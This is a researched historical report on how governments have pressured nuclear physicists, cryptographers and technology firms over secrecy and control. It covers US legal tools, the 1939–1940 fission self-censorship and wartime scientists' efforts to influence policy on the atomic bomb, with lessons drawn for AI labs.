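# What nuclear scientists, cryptographers and technology firms can teach AI labs in conflict with governments

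## The tools governments use and what counts as autonomy

Since 1939, scientists and companies in several fields have held knowledge or products that governments wanted to keep secret, restrict or use. Nuclear physicists came first, and cryptographers, who design and break codes, followed in the 1970s. Telephone, internet and device companies came next, and then AI labs, the companies and institutes that train the most capable AI models. The record covers ten conflicts. The earliest involves physicists who withheld results on nuclear fission in 1939 and 1940. The most recent include the 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025.

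### What states want

A state may want to deny such knowledge to its rivals, or it may want to use the knowledge itself. States wanted both with fission, because the same physics could arm a country and its enemy. Their interest in encryption is less obvious. The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency feared open publication would give foreign governments ciphers it could not easily break. Published research might also alert those governments to weaknesses in their own codes, or expose knowledge that endangered American codes. Theoretical papers could also shorten the life of code machines already in use, which stay in service for decades. In 1982 some machines from shortly after the Second World War were still running, and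 the NSA was working on equipment meant to last through 2030.

The US government clearly wants to use advanced AI. In June 2026 President Trump issued a directive to speed up the adoption of AI across the national security agencies, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). Five days earlier, *Executive Order Advances AI Cybersecurity, Frontier Models* (Edwards, 2026) had reported an executive order on AI cybersecurity and the secure deployment of the most advanced models, known as frontier models.

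The most portable asset a state might take from an AI lab is the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it, including by training away its refusals. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, notes that the release of trained weights creates a risk of spread with no direct nuclear parallel. Training methods are harder to take, since much of the know-how lies in code, data and the memory of what failed. A state that wants future models as well as the current one also needs the skilled staff who would build them.

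### Four freedoms

Safety-relevant autonomy is the freedom of researchers or a company to withhold dangerous work, publish warnings and defences, refuse uses they judge unsafe, and keep protections in their products. American physicists withheld work in 1940, when they kept papers on uranium out of the journals. In 1977, cryptographers presented new encryption schemes at a symposium after a written warning of prosecution. In 2026, Anthropic rejected Pentagon contract terms that would have allowed uses it judged unsafe. In 2016, Apple declined to write software that would have weakened the passcode lock on an iPhone the FBI wanted to open.

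Autonomy in this sense is narrower than independence in general. A company that fights an order because compliance would cost it sales is defending its business, even if its customers end up safer, though motives are often mixed. Withholding research and publishing it are opposite acts, but both count as autonomy because the researcher makes the choice rather than an official. A legal freedom can be worth little in practice if using it would lose a university department its grants or a company its largest customer.

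More autonomy does not always mean more safety. A researcher who is free to publish may publish a method that helps someone build a weapon. An official who stops a reckless release makes people safer by limiting someone's autonomy. Wallerstein reports that in 1982 the NSA worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through a voluntary system and do serious damage before anyone could object.

State control can also undermine national security. Businesses had by then come to depend on electronic communication and needed strong encryption against fraud and sabotage, so heavy secrecy about cryptography could have made the country less secure. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose history of early nuclear policy Hatz reviews, argue that even secrecy researchers choose for themselves can severely damage an organisation's deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs. A win for the researchers is therefore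 a success for autonomy, but whether the public benefited has to be judged separately.

### Tools that rest on consent

Governments have eight main tools, ranging roughly from mild to severe, and funding is the mildest. A government that pays for research can choose the topics, attach conditions to the money and stop paying. A 1980 American cryptography grant, quoted by Wallerstein, required the researcher to report any results that might need classification and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed them. This leverage lasts only while the researcher lacks other money, so it is weaker against labs financed by private investors.

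Voluntary prepublication review is a less restrictive tool, in which an author shows a paper to a government body or committee before publishing it. Officials may request cuts or a delay, but the author may refuse. In the early 1980s, a panel of American academics proposed such a system for cryptography, under which neither authors nor publishers would have to take part.

A security clearance is official permission to see secret information. Such access generally requires a background check, according to *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023), an overview by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. Congress has also told the president to set uniform procedures for denying access and notifying the person concerned, with an exception where following them could damage national security. A scientist with a clearance gains knowledge and a voice in secret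 decisions, and in return may have to sign a nondisclosure agreement that subjects later writing to review. The government can withdraw the clearance, which ends the scientist's part in secret work.

### Tools that impose secrecy

When a government classifies information, it formally marks it as secret and can penalise people who disclose it. The general American rules are in the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which the Congressional Research Service (2025) still treated as the governing order in December 2025. An authorised official may classify information only after identifying or describing the damage that disclosure could do to national security. The expected damage determines whether the information is classified as confidential, secret or top secret. Officials may not classify basic scientific research unless it clearly relates to national security.

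A condition that matters more to companies is that the government must own, produce, commission or control the information. A lab that develops a method with its own money and without a government contract is therefore probably outside the ordinary classification system. But a contractor, licensee or grantee that produces something it believes needs classification must protect the information and promptly send it to the responsible agency, which has thirty days to decide whether to classify it. So a lab that takes a government contract brings part of its work into that system.

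Nuclear information is the main exception to the usual secrecy rules. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created Restricted Data, a legal category that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. This is why such information is called "born secret". The Department of Energy's 1995 pamphlet *Protecting the Nation's Nuclear Information* says the category covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of uranium and plutonium, and the use of these materials to generate energy. Ordinary secrets expire on a set date or event unless officials extend them, but Restricted Data stays secret until the department reviews it.

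Under the Department of Energy's *10 CFR 1045.90* (2018), only the secretary or deputy secretary may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data, and must do so in writing. The department must then announce the decision publicly but need not reveal any details. An AI lab's research can be Restricted Data only if it concerns nuclear weapons or materials.

Secrecy orders restrict private inventors more directly, by forbidding them to disclose the contents of a patent application. The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* applies even where the government has no property interest in the invention. The patent office screens applications and shows sensitive ones to the defence agencies. If an agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the commissioner of patents must issue the order.

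The order restricts disclosure of the invention in any form, not just the application, according to *Secrecy Orders* (USPTO, 2022), part of the US Patent and Trademark Office's manual for examiners. It lasts a year, and the office can renew it a year at a time if the agency asks. The inventor can petition against it and, if refused, has sixty days to appeal to the secretary of commerce. An inventor who breaks the order risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. The law offers compensation, but if the two sides cannot settle, the agency may award no more than 75 per cent of the sum it considers just. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that a 1980 congressional report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

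Inventors can't easily predict a secrecy order because the list of sensitive subjects is itself secret. The most recent version the public can read dates from 1971 and includes solar photovoltaic generators and inflatable boats. According to patent office counts in Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity*, 6,471 orders were in force at the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The office issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before. None of the 356 went to private inventors, compared with 25 in 2023. Most orders bind inventors who work for the government or under contract to it, and who have less reason to object.

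That helps to explain why so few orders end up in court. A government order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects speech, limits such orders even when national security is at stake. Nestor argues that secrecy orders may be unconstitutional for this reason, but that inventors struggle to get a judge to hear the argument. A lab can also avoid secrecy orders by keeping its methods as trade secrets, because the process starts with a patent application.

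Export controls require a licence before goods, software or technical information go to foreigners. When the NSA and the cryptographers were arguing in the late 1970s, American law treated encryption with defence uses as a munition and required a licence to export it. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign colleague inside the United States can also count as exporting it. If officials are slow to grant licences, the requirement can work almost like a ban for a lab with international staff and customers in many countries. Export controls also overlap with secrecy orders, since 145 of the 356 new secrecy orders in 2024 were of a type meant mainly to prevent unlawful export.

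### Tools that compel or exclude

Compelled assistance is a legal order that makes a company help the government, sometimes by changing its own product, whereas the legal tools described so far stop people from doing something. American judges have issued such orders under the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue the orders they need to carry out their work. In Britain, a minister can serve a technical capability notice, which requires a company to keep the technical ability to help with investigations and forbids it to reveal the notice without permission. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require firms to accept defence orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders.

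The last tool is exclusion from government contracts. In the ordinary form, the state stops buying from a supplier. In the harsher form, the US government designates the supplier a supply-chain risk, meaning it has found that the supplier endangers government systems, and bars its products from those systems. The supplier can also lose other customers, because contractors may have to keep its products out of their government work.

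Putting exclusion at the severe end is a judgement about its effects. A company that loses every government contract keeps all four freedoms in law. It can still publish, withhold, refuse and protect as it likes, and nobody has a right to sell to the Pentagon. A classification order seems much harsher in law, but a researcher under one can still refuse particular uses of their work. How much a tool hurts depends on what its target needs, so a single ranking cannot settle which side had more power in a given dispute.

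### Questions for each case

This report compares the cases by asking what each side wanted, what leverage it had, and what the two sides agreed or one of them imposed. Public statements are a poor guide to what each side wanted, because officials and companies both tend to describe their interests as principles. Leverage could be legal power, money, scarce skill, public sympathy or the option of taking the work elsewhere.

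The fourth question is how long the result lasted. Many settlements rest on rules that a new government can rewrite, so a promise from one president's officials may last only four years. In 1997 a commission authorised by Congress, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, reported that over fifty years a new order on classification had followed every change of party in the White House except Kennedy's. Some of these orders reversed the policies of the one before.

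The fifth and hardest question is what would probably have happened otherwise. If physicists abroad published the same result a month later, withholding it achieved little. If one company refused a contract and a rival took it, the refusal kept the first company out of the work but may not have changed how the military used the technology. Answers to this question are estimates because, as Ord observes in one of the studies that Hatz reviews, there are no direct counterfactuals in history.

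The ten cases are also far from a random sample, because they are famous and mostly American. Disputes become famous when somebody resists in public, so the record over-represents people who had the will and the means to fight. Companies that complied quietly and researchers who dropped a project after a telephone call left little trace. Still more cases are missing because the people bound by those 6,471 secrecy orders cannot describe what they invented. Hatz reports a similar complaint about nuclear history, that scholars reason from a single case and a record that may be biased. Researchers in a country without strong courts or a First Amendment would also have had fewer ways to resist. The ten cases can show that a strategy has worked at least once and how it failed elsewhere, but they cannot show how often it works.

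## Physicists who censored their own fission research, 1939–1940

In the earliest of the ten cases, a handful of physicists tried during 1939 and 1940 to keep results on nuclear fission out of the journals because they feared that Germany would use fission to build a bomb. No official had ordered them to do this, and the government hardly took part. Fission is the splitting of an atomic nucleus after a neutron strikes it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered it in uranium in Berlin in December 1938. The physicists' first attempt at secrecy failed in April 1939, but a second took effect in the summer of 1940.

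### Szilard's patent and Fermi's "Nuts!"

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought of a nuclear chain reaction five years before anyone knew about fission. If a neutron could make a nucleus give off two neutrons, those two could do the same to two more nuclei, and the reaction would multiply. According to the research group AI Impacts, he patented the idea in 1934 and offered the patent to the British War Office so that it would be kept secret, and the office had agreed by 1936.

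Patents normally make inventions public, so historians have wondered why Szilard wanted one. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) treats the patent as the only means a scientist then had of restricting how others used his work. The historian Alex Wellerstein gave Katja Grace another explanation in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014): Szilard wanted military officials to notice the idea and pay for research, which they didn't do.

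In 1935 Szilard proposed that physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries agree to share dangerous results only with each other. Leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent, and found scientific secrecy alien. By December 1938 Szilard had given up on the chain reaction and asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A month later, after hearing about fission, he cabled London to disregard the request.

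Szilard was in New York, without a job, and wanted to reach the physicists most likely to think of a chain reaction, including Enrico Fermi, an Italian Nobel laureate who had just arrived at Columbia University. In the dictated memoir *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalled asking Isidor Rabi, a Columbia professor, to tell Fermi that the subject should stay secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi went to ask why, Fermi said a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it may kill you. Szilard thought he and Fermi were both trying to be conservative, Fermi by playing down the danger and he by assuming the worst and taking precautions.

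Nobody yet knew how many neutrons each fission releases. A chain reaction continues only if each fission causes at least one more on average, and many neutrons escape or are absorbed without causing one. The more neutrons each fission releases, the smaller the fraction that must split another nucleus. That fraction is half if each fission releases two neutrons, but less than a third if it releases three and a half. The true number is about 2.5, so about 40 percent must split another nucleus.

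Szilard borrowed $2,000 and rented radium for a neutron source. On 3 March 1939, he and Walter Zinn, a physicist who had suitable equipment at Columbia, detected neutrons from fission. Fermi's team found them too. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission released about two neutrons, which made a chain reaction look only barely possible.

### A letter, then a scheme

On 2 February, before these experiments, Szilard had written to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group in the field. He warned that fission might lead to extremely dangerous bombs and that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing. He said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, about his fission work and a refugee who needed help, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable came, and Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed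 that the Americans had dropped the idea. In mid-March they reported in the journal *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia physicists were hesitating at the same time. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and the next day the physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*, the leading American physics journal. Three days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but said "this is a democracy" and that he would accept the majority's wish. He arranged for the journal to delay printing.

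Then news of the French article arrived, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. If Columbia withheld its results, he argued, Joliot would have to do the same, since the Americans could read his results but he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department, who took weeks to decide.

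On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee who knew Halban well, cabled Halban a plan he had drafted with Szilard. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing until everyone was sure that publication would do no harm. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately.

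The plan quickly gained support. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft backed it and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist then visiting Princeton, doubted that anyone could keep such results from military experts, but drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers, and John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also joined the effort. The French physicists had not yet agreed.

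### Why Joliot refused

Joliot's group replied around 5 April that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". They added that Szilard's promised message had never arrived and that the American press had already reported the Carnegie group's work. That work concerned neutrons that emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction, but a later press release had wrongly treated the French discovery as confirming it. Szilard cabled back that the Carnegie group's results were harmless and that the group had agreed to cooperate. Joliot answered the same day that he would publish.

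The press leak therefore probably didn't decide the matter, since Joliot still refused after Szilard had explained it away. Weart drew on the French physicists' later recollections to reconstruct their other reasons. Joliot believed in open science. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group had proposed. A letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American might have persuaded them. They wanted to develop nuclear power, and feared they would struggle to raise money if others published first. They didn't expect papers passing among four countries to stay out of German and Soviet hands. They also thought a bomb was many years away, which was correct for the only kind anyone then had in mind, one made of tons of natural uranium.

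Pegram, who did not know how much support Szilard had gathered, soon decided that Columbia should publish too. According to Szilard, Pegram acted on a mistaken belief that Columbia's results had leaked. Rabi had come to that conclusion after visiting the University of Illinois and finding that a physicist there knew the results. Szilard had told the physicist himself, under a pledge of secrecy.

### What the April paper set off

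On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The figure was too high, and it made a chain reaction look much easier than the Columbia estimate had. Officials then moved quickly, as Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) describe in *Nuclear Fission*. In Germany the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, which held a conference on 29 April. The participants decided to secure all of the country's uranium, and the official in charge banned exports of uranium compounds. Two chemists in Hamburg, Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, had written separately to the War Office on 24 April about a possible explosive. By the time war broke out, Germany was the only power with a military office devoted solely to fission.

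In Britain the physicist George Thomson alerted the government, and on 26 April a minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to obtain as much Belgian uranium as they could. Grace concluded in a 2015 study of Szilard that the French paper led several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes, according to *New report*, a summary by the study's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The timing supports a link, but "weapons programmes" is too strong for most of what began that spring. By the autumn British officials were close to dropping the subject. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Birmingham, revived it in 1940 by calculating that a few kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form (isotope) of uranium that splits most readily, would be enough for a bomb.

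If Joliot had kept silent, the pact might have delayed the German office by some months, though nobody can show that it would have. Weart thinks the plan very nearly succeeded, and only Paris and Columbia were then doing this kind of experiment. But keeping the number of neutrons secret could not have hidden the larger idea that fission might cause a huge explosion. At the end of April, American newspapers were reporting a debate among physicists over whether an experiment might blow up two miles of landscape. German scientists had discovered fission and could have measured the neutrons themselves.

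### The second attempt

When war began in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. Americans, whose country was still at peace, kept publishing. Szilard drafted a letter to President Roosevelt, signed by Albert Einstein, that led to a government committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards. Szilard hoped the committee would organise secrecy as well as research. He suggested that young physicists who gave up publications should receive extra pay, perhaps from a special fund, because they had not yet made their reputations. The committee did little. At a meeting in late April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

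Szilard had already begun holding back his own work. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a paper arguing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, and asked the journal to hold it. Weart presents this as a sacrifice for secrecy, and Szilard's own account shows that it was also a way to put pressure on the government. He and Einstein planned to tell officials that Szilard would publish unless they asked him not to and took some action on the research. The committee met again and asked him to wait. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student in Fermi's circle, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

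The next dispute was about carbon. Slow neutrons split uranium-235 far more readily than fast ones, so a reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. Ordinary water absorbs too many. Heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen, works well but was extremely scarce. Graphite, a form of carbon, was available by the ton. If graphite absorbed few enough neutrons, a country could build a reactor without separating isotopes or producing heavy water.

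In the spring of 1940, Anderson and Fermi used graphite bought with the first money from the government to measure how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, and found that it absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the value. Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had allowed the earlier results to be published the year before, now asked Fermi to keep this one secret, and Fermi did.

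In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper on uranium-238, the common isotope. Turner had worked out that neutrons in a reactor would turn some of it into a new element, later named plutonium, which he expected to be fissionable. Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium much more easily than they can separate the two isotopes of uranium, so Turner had unknowingly described what Weart calls the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, implying an official policy that did not exist, and Turner asked the journal to delay publishing his.

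Despite Szilard's efforts, the 15 June issue of the *Physical Review* included a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting that they had made neptunium, the first step toward plutonium. They had not connected their work with the fission problem. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Szilard had been persuading authors one at a time, and this method could not stop papers by people he had not thought to ask.

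### Breit's committee

Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist who knew Szilard, was better placed to act because he had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences and sat in its research arm, the National Research Council. He proposed censorship at a council meeting, and the council set up a committee on publications, with Breit in charge of the subcommittee on uranium. Weart dates the proposal to around the start of June, while Henry Smyth's official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), dates it to April.

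Breit wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. When editors had doubts about a paper, they sent it to Breit, who usually circulated it to the subcommittee and told them the outcome. Journals published the harmless papers, and only a limited number of researchers could read the sensitive ones. Breit told the editors that he expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

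Some editors were surprised, but they agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory that had just published the neptunium letter, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but now felt the country was "essentially on a war basis". Within a few weeks, American fission research had disappeared from the journals. When Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium that December, they sent two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details stayed out of print until after the war, as Bernstein recounts in *Secrets*.

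The physicists' procedure had no legal backing, but at least one government official was involved. Smyth lists Briggs, the chairman of the president's uranium committee, among the members of Breit's subcommittee. Weart is therefore only partly right to describe the procedure as entirely the physicists' own, without government participation.

### What had changed since 1939

The war made the largest difference. While Breit was writing to the editors, German troops were pursuing the remains of the French army, and colleagues who had found secrecy repellent could now see the reason for it. The war also reduced the number of laboratories that had to agree. The 1939 plan needed the agreement of laboratories in four countries, and one refusal was enough to defeat it. By June 1940 those in the warring countries had already stopped publishing their fission research, so Breit needed only the Americans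 to agree.

Breit also had standing that Szilard lacked. Szilard was a guest at a laboratory in 1939, and his first letter to Joliot committed only himself. Breit wrote as chairman of a subcommittee of the country's leading scientific body, and Pegram and the Nobel laureate Harold Urey sat on the subcommittee with him.

Control of the journals also mattered. Tate had already cooperated in 1939, and Blackett had expected *Nature* to do the same. But under that first scheme, an author had to ask for the delay. Joliot didn't, so *Nature* printed his paper. Breit had the editors check papers, which worked even when authors had no idea their results were dangerous. Maurer, in *Self-Governance in Science*, a history of private rule-making by scientists, also stresses that nearly all nuclear physics papers in America passed through the *Physical Review*. Censorship would have been harder if the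 field had published through many outlets.

Protecting authors' credit probably helped, but it cannot explain the different outcomes by itself. The 1939 plan had already offered proof of priority, but Joliot also needed visible results to attract money for nuclear power. Breit's promise of later publication mattered more to American physicists because their rivals were under the same restriction.

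### Did secrecy mislead the Germans?

The strongest claim for the campaign concerns Fermi's unpublished measurement of neutron absorption in carbon. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured absorption in German graphite and concluded that carbon was unsuitable. The German programme turned to heavy water and never obtained enough. Weart argues that if Fermi had published, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed". Maurer goes further, writing that physicists "helped stop Nazi Germany from acquiring an atomic bomb". Weart also gives evidence that the secrecy had a drawback for the Allies. French scientists who escaped to England favoured heavy water, and the British followed them in treating carbon as an unlikely choice.

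Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, challenge the German half of this story. They translated the wartime reports and recalculated the measurements. Physicists express absorption as a cross section, the target area that a nucleus presents to a neutron, and here the unit is the millibarn. Both sides worked it out from how far neutrons spread through graphite:

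σₐ = 1 / (3*N*²σₛ*L*²)

Here σₐ is the absorption cross section, *N* is the number of atoms per unit volume, σₛ is the scattering cross section (how readily carbon deflects a neutron) and *L* is the distance measured in the experiment. Both the Americans and the Germans used a scattering value nearly a fifth too low, which made their absorption figures too high.

Recalculated with modern values, Bothe's graphite absorbed about 7.7 millibarns, against 3.15 for pure carbon, mainly because it contained about seven parts per million of boron, a powerful absorber. A German theorist had calculated that a reactor could tolerate at most 7.8 millibarns, so the best graphite Germany made in quantity was barely within that limit. Bothe had underestimated the boron because he burned a sample and measured the ash, not knowing that boron escapes during burning. Fermi ran into the same puzzle in the same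 month. His 1940 value of 3 millibarns, which Pegram kept secret, was close to the truth largely because of an experimental error. When the Americans repeated the experiment in 1942, they got 4.9 millibarns.

The Germans did learn about the boron in April 1941, when Wilhelm Hanle found it at Göttingen. According to an army review of February 1942, the graphite contained impurities, but making anything purer was practically impossible. Germany had lost its imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, in January 1940, and it needed its coal-based coke for steel. The Americans solved the same problem only after finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania in the winter of 1941–42. Fermi's reactor ran in December 1942. Park and colleagues conclude that the German decision was a rational response to shortages, and that Werner Heisenberg, the programme's best-known physicist,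 was wrong to blame Bothe for it after the war.

This weakens the case for secrecy but doesn't defeat it. Heisenberg had predicted an absorption of 3 millibarns for pure carbon, and Bothe's result seemed to refute him. A published American figure would have supported Heisenberg's prediction and given the Germans a reason to look for impurities almost a year before Hanle found them, while the army was still interested. It would not have given them clean coke, and a method of removing the boron with chlorine came only in 1947. According to MIRI's summary, Grace judged that the secrecy probably slowed the German project "in expectation" (averaged over the ways events might have gone), but may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. That seems about right. The physicists could not have known in 1940 that the project would fall behind. Withholding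 the figure did little harm, and they feared that publishing it would help Germany build a bomb.

### From private censorship to state secrecy

Breit's arrangement was still nominally in force in June 1945, but few papers reached the committee by then because most American physicists had gone into war work. Wellerstein told Grace that secrecy had developed gradually. Individual self-censorship became censorship by the journals, then government secrecy under civilian scientists, and finally military secrecy after the Army took over the bomb project in 1942.

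The secrecy soon affected the physicists who had begun it. Szilard recalled that in the spring of 1940 Briggs at first wanted to leave him and Fermi out of a meeting on uranium because the matter was secret, though they did attend. Soon afterwards Briggs dissolved a technical subcommittee they had joined. He feared awkward questions in Congress if the government spent money on the advice of people who had not long been American citizens. By 1945, when Szilard petitioned against using the bomb on Japan, he no longer had any say over what was kept secret. According to Wellerstein, those who set up the system had expected it to be temporary, and even the military planners who inherited it thought most of it would end soon after the war.

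## Physicists who advised from inside the government, 1944–1954

By 1942 the Army controlled the American bomb project, and the leading fission physicists worked on it. They could no longer publish, but they knew things that almost nobody outside the project did, and a few could get an appointment with a minister or a president. From 1944 some tried to use this knowledge and access to change what their governments did with the bomb. They lost nearly every argument over the next decade, and in 1954 the American government revoked the security clearance of its best-known scientific adviser, Robert Oppenheimer.

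### Groves's compartments

General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each worker to know only what the job required. Under this policy, called compartmentalisation, many employees did not know they were helping to build a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016). Oppenheimer, who directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, objected that science could not work that way. According to an article in Truthout, he and others won considerable openness, but only within the laboratory.

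The policy also restricted whom a scientist could talk to. Anyone worried about how the government would use the bomb had to raise the concern through the Army, with the officers responsible for delivering the bomb. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the Met Lab) had solved most of their wartime problems by 1944 and had time to think about how the bomb would be used. John Simpson, a young physicist there, later recalled that security rules had kept him from learning that senior colleagues were already discussing the same questions. Byers (2002) recounts in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that the Army ordered the younger scientists to meet only in twos and threes, but that they organised seminars anyway.

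### Bohr's two interviews

Niels Bohr had better access than any of the other physicists. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, joined the British team on the bomb project, and soon concluded that the bomb would badly damage relations with the Soviet Union if Moscow first learned of it when it was used. He wanted Britain and America to tell the Soviets beforehand that the bomb existed, so that the three countries could negotiate international control after the war.

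Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British side, was sympathetic, and so was Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice close to President Roosevelt. They helped Bohr get two interviews, which Aaserud describes in *Niels Bohr’s mission for an ‘open world’*. Winston Churchill saw him on 16 May 1944, three weeks before the Normandy landings, and seems to have barely let him explain himself. On 26 August Roosevelt praised Bohr's ideas and promised to raise them with Churchill.

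The two leaders met in September at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and signed a short secret agreement that rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. Its last clause, which appears in the Nuclear Museum's *Churchill's Copy of the Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire*, called for enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". The Soviet physicist Peter Kapitza had written to invite Bohr to Moscow. Bohr had written his refusal together with the British secret service, but Churchill still told his science adviser, Lord Cherwell, that Bohr was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

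Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, did little better than Bohr, which suggests that Bohr's failure was not due only to his being a foreigner with a famously inaudible voice. In *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944), Bush described being called to the White House a few days after Hyde Park and hearing Roosevelt discuss postwar atomic policy, including parts the president had never raised with him. Bush feared that too close a partnership with Britain would damage relations with Russia, but he kept quiet because Cherwell was in the room. He had also heard a garbled version of Bohr's plan, in which Britain and America alone would control the bomb and keep the peace.

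Roosevelt showed the Hyde Park agreement to none of his advisers, according to the Department of Energy. After his death, American officials had no authenticated text, and Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for a photocopy. Churchill's reply is preserved as *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. British officials had no more success than Bush. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 gave London a veto by requiring each country's consent before the other used the bomb, but *Britain and Hiroshima* (2023) describes how Churchill rebuffed officials who tried to influence policy on the bomb.

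Better access might not have changed the outcome, because Stalin already knew about the project from his spies. Telling him could still have shown good faith.

### Rotblat leaves

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, joined the project because he feared a German bomb. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned the attempt, he asked to leave, and he left in December. By his own account, security officers confronted him with a file of false accusations that he planned to join the Soviets. He agreed not to tell colleagues his real reasons and told them instead that he was worried about his family in Poland.

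Rotblat is usually remembered as the only scientist who left the project on grounds of conscience. His biographer Andrew Brown argues that the authorities also partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to take British or American nationality, and Groves did not want people who knew about the bomb scattering around the world after the war. Either way, Rotblat had refused to do work he judged wrong, which is one of the four freedoms. His refusal had no visible effect on the bomb, partly because he had promised silence, so nobody could follow his example.

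Most of his colleagues carried on. Richard Feynman later said that in the rush he had forgotten to think about why he joined. Groves had his own reasons to continue. Byers reports that in March 1945 an undersecretary of war asked him whether anyone was flinching from using the bomb. Groves answered that holding back would make a mess of everything, including the reputations of those who had authorised the work. The two men agreed that they would still need to go ahead after Germany's defeat ended the race.

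### The Franck Report

That spring Leo Szilard, who had led the secrecy campaign of 1939 and 1940, tried to warn Roosevelt about a postwar arms race. Roosevelt died on 12 April with Einstein's letter introducing Szilard unopened on his desk. President Truman's staff sent Szilard to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. Byrnes thought that possessing the bomb would make the Russians "more manageable", while Szilard had come to argue that it would make them less so.

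Stimson had set up the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials and science administrators, to advise on the bomb. Four physicists served as its scientific panel: Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Met Lab. According to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*, Lawrence suggested on 31 May that a demonstration might persuade Japan to surrender. The others objected that the bomb might fail, that the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the area, and that a demonstration would waste the shock of a first attack. The committee recommended dropping the bomb without warning on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes, and Stimson told Truman of the recommendation on 6 June.

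Five days later, seven Met Lab scientists completed a reply to a question the committee had already answered. James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, chaired the group. He had joined the project on condition that he could put his views to senior officials before anyone used the bomb. The Department of Energy writes that Compton had briefed the laboratory on the committee's conclusions. But Byers thinks Compton told the senior staff that the committee existed, not what it would advise, which would fit with the scientists writing as if the matter were still open.

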